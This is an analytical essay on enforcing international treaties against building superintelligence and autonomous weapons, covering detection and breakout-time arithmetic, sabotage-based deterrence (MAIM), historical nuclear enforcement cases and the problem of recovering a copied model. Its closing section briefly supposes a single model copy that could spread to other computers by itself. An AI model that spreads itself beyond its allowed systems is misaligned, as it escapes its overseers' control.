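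Countries are now building autonomous weapons in public. Even if a ban only drove this work into hiding, it would make it harder to test the weapons on a large scale, train soldiers to use them and sell them abroad. This weakens the argument that a ban would be pointless because countries would build the weapons in secret. Armed groups would also find it harder to buy them. Project Ploughshares reports that such groups have already used drones in at least nine African countries, though it doesn't say that these drones were autonomous.

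Open development also makes a later ban harder to verify. Every year, more armies will have tested software and engineers who know how to write it, and inspectors could not remove that knowledge. Altmann warned in 2024 that the opportunity for a preventive ban might close within a few years. The experts in Geneva have until the end of 2028 to produce a draft.

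## What happens after a violation is found

In January 1961 the American strategist Fred Iklé asked in *Foreign Affairs*, "after detection—what?" People debating a nuclear test ban were arguing about how to catch cheats, and Iklé thought they had neglected what would happen next. He had already argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), a RAND study, that the risk of detection deters a government only if it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In the 1961 article, as quoted in Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001), he warned that a government will still cheat if it thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

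Iklé distinguished between restorative and punitive military responses to a violation. In a restorative response, the injured country builds whatever it would have had without the treaty. Iklé thought this was a weak deterrent, because the cheat gains if nobody notices and is no worse off if somebody does. A punitive response leaves the cheat worse off than if it had kept to the treaty, but the injured country has to pay for more weapons and risk a fiercer arms race.

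To restore the balance after another country secretly trains AI, a country would have to start training too. But a country that accepted a ban because it thought superintelligence might kill everyone can't very credibly threaten to build it.

### Responding in time

A ban can stop a violator from finishing a forbidden system only if

detection time + response time < breakout time

Suppose the owner of 10,000 H100s at a declared site secretly starts a forbidden training run. Each chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 293 days and a run of 10²⁵ takes about 29. A yearly inspection on a date the owner can't predict has an 80 per cent chance of falling during the longer run, but only an 8 per cent chance during the shorter one.

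Inspectors who arrive on the last day are too late. If the run lasts B days, governments need R days to stop it, and inspectors come every I days, the chance of stopping it is

(B − R) / I

with a minimum of zero and a maximum of 100 per cent.

| Inspections | Time needed to respond | Chance of stopping 10²⁶ FLOP | Chance of stopping 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | none | 80% | 8% |
| Every year | 14 days | 76% | 4% |
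| Every year | 60 days | 64% | 0% |
| Every 30 days | 14 days | 100% | 50% |
| Every 30 days | 60 days | 100% | 0% |

These figures assume that inspectors always recognise a forbidden run. Meters that report continuously could cut detection time to hours, but they would not help with a 29-day run if governments took 60 days to act.

Scher and colleagues set short deadlines in their draft treaty for this reason. An accused government must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's Executive Council then orders a challenge inspection, the government has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. These deadlines add up to at least six days, while 10,000 H100s could complete 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft's limit, in about three. The procedure therefore can't stop the smallest forbidden runs at a site this large, and it relies on those runs not being dangerous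 enough to matter.

Longer breakout times would make it easier to respond to a violation. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They don't propose this because people would lose the benefits of today's AI. But if the chips remain, a government could expel the inspectors and use the ones it already has. Other governments would know about the violation immediately, but they might have only weeks to respond.

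Governments could rarely act fast enough to prevent the deployment of autonomous weapons, since an army with finished software might install it within days. They would have to deter the use of these weapons instead.

### The range of responses

The speeds in this table are rough estimates based on the draft treaty and on past disputes.

| Response | Who decides | Speed | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
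| Questions and inspections | the accused government and the treaty's council | days to weeks | governments that refuse or can block the council |
| Criminal penalties | national police and courts | days to seize equipment, often years to convict | state programmes |
| Sanctions and chip cut-offs | the UN Security Council or a group of governments | months to years | states with enough chips, their own factories or powerful friends |
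| Sabotage | usually one government, in secret | hours to carry out, but months or years to prepare | well-protected projects and hidden sites |
| Military force | one government or a coalition | hours to weeks after a decision | nuclear-armed states and hidden sites |

Questions and inspections require few resources and can clear up an honest misunderstanding. Under the draft treaty, officials may watch a suspected site while they wait to enter and may search people and vehicles leaving it. But both the accuser and the accused have to approve the inspectors, so an uncooperative government could delay an inspection by arguing over who conducts it.

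Criminal penalties work best against companies and individuals, because police can seize the chips long before a trial. Scher and colleagues suggest countries might even treat the deliberate pursuit of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. They also recommend incentives. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994, helped keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. A ban on AI research would also leave some highly skilled people out of work.

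Sanctions usually depend on institutions other than the one that finds the violation. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA can't punish anyone. It reports violations to the Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force, and each country then has to enforce the sanctions itself. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. Cutting off chip sales would do little to stop a project that already had its chips, unless the chips needed regularly renewed licences to keep running.

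The best-known example of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010, reportedly the work of the United States and Israel. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Scher works, estimates that the worm affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have. AI developers can also recover from sabotage by restarting from a copy of the model saved before the attack.

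Under the draft treaty, any member with credible evidence may resort to sabotage or military strikes without asking the Executive Council, which reviews the attack afterwards. The attacker has to publish its reasons and stop when the threat is over. The other members promise not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression, though a government whose data centres had just been attacked might not keep that promise.

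### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on sabotage, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a country tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would disable the project, starting with covert interference and escalating to cyberattacks and physical strikes if necessary. Countries that expected this would have less reason to try. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that a situation like this may be the default.

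Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Their main red line is AI research done entirely by AI systems, because this could quickly turn a small lead into a decisive one. They also recommend inspections, ongoing talks about where the red lines are, and restraint in protecting AI projects against sabotage.

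MIRI objects that fully automated research is too late a red line, because a rival might have very little time to act. Such automation is also hard to detect from abroad, and countries can approach it gradually. For example, as Claude took over more of Anthropic's research during 2026, there was no obvious moment when a rival should have attacked.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes the risks of each side relying on poor information. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing project and sabotage the project, or it might miss a new method that needs few chips. Each side might also attack early because it expects the other to do so.

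Researchers at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, doubt that the threat of attack would deter anyone, because a country would lose its AI programme whether it stopped voluntarily or was successfully attacked. It may as well keep going and hope that no attack succeeds.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They say most forecasts put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months or years, which would leave time to act. They add that even a determined country would have to spend money protecting its project, which would slow it down. They also argue that vague red lines can work. The United States has never specified exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. That is a fair point about vagueness, but a secret training run, unlike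 a national power cut, may go unnoticed.

MIRI is not objecting to force itself. Its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries in an agreement should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". MIRI wants earlier red lines that are easier to monitor, such as making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Earlier red lines would give other countries more time to respond, but would also mean threatening projects that might be harmless.

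In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney estimates how likely MAIM is to slow AI development by at least six months. For the case in which China tries to stop the United States, he gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 per cent chance that it would then attack effectively, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent. The figures are personal judgements, and Delaney notes that China would be less likely to attack if it expected a fierce response.

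The threat of sabotage could also encourage secrecy, because a rival can't attack a data centre it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres are too big and hot to put underground easily, but satellites can't reliably find clusters much smaller than 10,000 H100s. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that such deterrence will be temporary, since hardware and methods will keep improving. It adds that the threat works only if the important decision-makers already believe in it.

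### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad that Iraq had not yet switched on. Iraq had declared the reactor and the IAEA was inspecting it, so Israel acted on a fear about the future rather than a proven violation. Historians still disagree about how close Osirak would have brought Iraq to a bomb. Iraq responded to the attack with the larger, secret programme that inspectors missed before the 1991 war.

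*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (2018) examines Iraq from 1991 to 2003 and three other cases. Koch, Scheber and Guthe wrote it for the National Institute for Public Policy, the think tank that later published Dodge and Hochberg's attack on AI arms control. They conclude that the violator usually cared more about cheating than other governments cared about stopping it. Several members of the Security Council wanted to resume normal business with Iraq within a few years, while Saddam Hussein thought his regime was at stake.

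In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days because it had obstructed weapons inspectors. The inspectors did not return until November 2002, and Koch and colleagues call the bombing counterproductive. The 2003 invasion, whose toll they describe as enormous, settled whether Iraq was complying, but by then Iraq had no active weapons programme to stop.

North Korea had much longer to break out than a secret AI project would need. In 1993, after receiving intelligence about undeclared plutonium, the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but then suspended its withdrawal. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it froze its known plutonium production in return for fuel and help with new reactors. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci said sanctions were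 instrumental in getting North Korea's leaders to make those decisions.

The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, 13 years after the IAEA's demand. Diplomacy had delayed the programme, but other countries never found a penalty they were willing to impose that would make North Korea give it up. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the test, but North Korea kept its weapons.

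Iran's case went further towards a settlement. After its secret facilities were exposed, the IAEA reported Iran to the Security Council, and years of sanctions and negotiations led to a 2015 deal in which Iran accepted limits and close inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, even though the IAEA was still finding that Iran had kept to the deal. Iran then began to breach the limits. A country is less likely to give in to sanctions if it doubts that complying will end them.

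On June 12, 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit on June 13. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day, and the United States joined nine days later. The 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). But 17 months later, the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material.

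Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites. In September 2026 the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, warned that inspectors had been given virtually no access to the country's nuclear facilities for six months, according to Israel National News' *IAEA* (2026). On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*. The attacks may well have delayed an Iranian bomb, but they also made it much harder for outsiders to know what Iran still had. An attack on a country's AI data centres could have the same effect, and a surviving secret project would need less specialised equipment than a uranium plant.

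Koch and colleagues found one peaceful success. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty limiting missile defences. The Americans demanded its removal for more than six years, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed. Soviet leaders had expected the Americans to find the radar but thought they could live with the reaction, which is the calculation that worried Iklé. Patience worked partly because the radar wasn't an urgent threat and the Soviet Union could take it down. A nearly finished superintelligence would be an urgent threat, and its developer couldn't undo it.

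All four of these cases involve proven violations, so they can't show how often the fear of a response prevented one.

### Acting on doubtful evidence

Governments will often have to decide before they are sure. Suppose H is the harm from ignoring a real project, C is the harm from attacking an innocent one, and p is the chance that the project is real. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting if

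p > C / (C + H)

If attacking an innocent target is as bad as ignoring a real secret project, a government should attack only when it thinks a suspected project is more likely real than not. If ignoring a real project is nine times as bad, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and nine out of ten attacks at that threshold would hit innocent targets. The people most frightened of superintelligence would therefore be the most likely to start a war by mistake. This calculation assumes that the attack would work and that the only choices are to attack or do nothing.

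Governments can act on weaker evidence if their response does less harm. For example, a treaty could require the owner of a declared site suspected of a violation to switch off the chips there until inspectors have finished. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, shutting down 10,000 of them for ten days would cost about $5 million, which other members could repay if the accusation proved false. The shutdown would also stop any training run there, so governments would no longer have to act within the breakout time. Scher and colleagues' draft allows the Executive Council to restrict a violator's AI activities, but only after it has found a violation.

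A rival could abuse automatic shutdowns by making false accusations. The draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, and shutdowns would need a similar limit. Automatic shutdowns would also do nothing about hidden sites, where the evidence is likely to be weakest.

Other countries may not believe the accuser. Roberts describes how the Reagan administration failed to convince many allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan and could not persuade critics that the plant had made weapons. Roberts adds that allies sometimes find it easier to dispute the evidence than to join in punishment. After Roberts wrote, the false claims about Iraq's weapons gave allies better reasons for doubt.

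The draft treaty tries to reduce such disputes by giving the United States and China everything its technical body learns, while each continues its own investigations. This would help settle disputes over measurements from declared sites. But the best evidence of a hidden project might come from a spy, in which case the accuser would have to choose between protecting the spy and convincing everyone else.

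### Countries outside the agreement

A country that never joined the agreement hasn't violated it, but its AI could be just as dangerous. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that a Chinese company would catch up after only about six months if the United States paused alone, and that someone else would catch up after perhaps a couple of years if China paused too. Their draft therefore extends chip cut-offs, and even force, to countries that stay out.

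Their precedent for acting against a country that withdraws is the Security Council's sanctions on North Korea, imposed after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the council's authority comes from the UN Charter, which nearly every country has accepted. A treaty among a group of countries would give them a much weaker legal basis for attacking a country outside it. The draft relies on the right of self-defence, but many governments would dispute that this right covers attacking a data centre that has not yet harmed anyone.

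Among outsiders, small countries that depend on imported chips are the least able to resist. A large country with its own chip factories would be harder to deal with, and one with nuclear weapons might be impossible to attack safely. Scher and colleagues mention technical ways to make leaving harder, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but their draft doesn't require them.

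Members also have to care enough to act. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern countries showed little interest in making North Korea comply with the nuclear treaty, and East Asian countries showed little in making Iraq comply. If governments believe that superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, they have a stronger reason to cooperate. If they think its owner could control it, countries friendly with the owner may prefer to do nothing.

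### When the violator is a great power

The five permanent members of the Security Council can veto sanctions or military action against themselves. The draft treaty has a similar weakness, because its Executive Council initially consists of the United States and China, and both must agree to a challenge inspection. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter, because a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

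Scher and colleagues probably had little choice but to include the veto, since neither the United States nor China is likely to join a treaty that lets others overrule it on national security. A refusal would still be informative. If China had evidence against an American site and the United States blocked an inspection, China would become more suspicious and could respond on its own, because the veto only stops the treaty's institutions from acting.

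Recent experience with Russia suggests such responses may be mild. In January 2023 the United States formally accused Russia of violating New START by refusing inspections. The commission that handled disputes worked by consensus, and Russia had stopped attending. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, and in June the United States revoked Russian inspectors' visas, according to Wasil and colleagues. Both countries said they would stay within the limits on nuclear weapons, but neither could check the other's compliance as thoroughly as before.

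That was tolerable because each side already had enough nuclear weapons to deter the other, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little. A hidden superintelligence might overturn the balance of power. If one great power refused to stop a suspected project, the other could accept the risk, restart its own programme or attack a nuclear-armed rival. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

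### Whether a copied model can be recovered

A trained model is a computer file that can be copied, so a response after training has finished may come too late. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Inspectors can account for plutonium by weighing it, but they cannot prove that a developer has deleted every copy of a file, even if the developer hands over the original and destroys its data centre in front of witnesses.

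Governments could still limit the use of a hidden copy. A large model needs powerful chips to run, and inspectors could prevent anyone from running it at declared sites. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the one-terabyte model would fit on about 13 of them, plus a few more for working memory. The draft treaty allows unregistered clusters of up to 16 H100s. The owner could run a copy at a small hidden site, but running thousands of copies would take far more chips and be harder to hide.

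This might be enough if the model were dangerous only when many copies were running, for instance if its owner needed thousands of them to automate AI research. It would not be enough if a single copy could help someone make a biological weapon or could spread to other computers by itself. Scher and colleagues therefore want to stop development before anyone trains such a model. Otherwise, they write, governments would have to control both the training and the running of AI models, which would require much more intrusive inspections.
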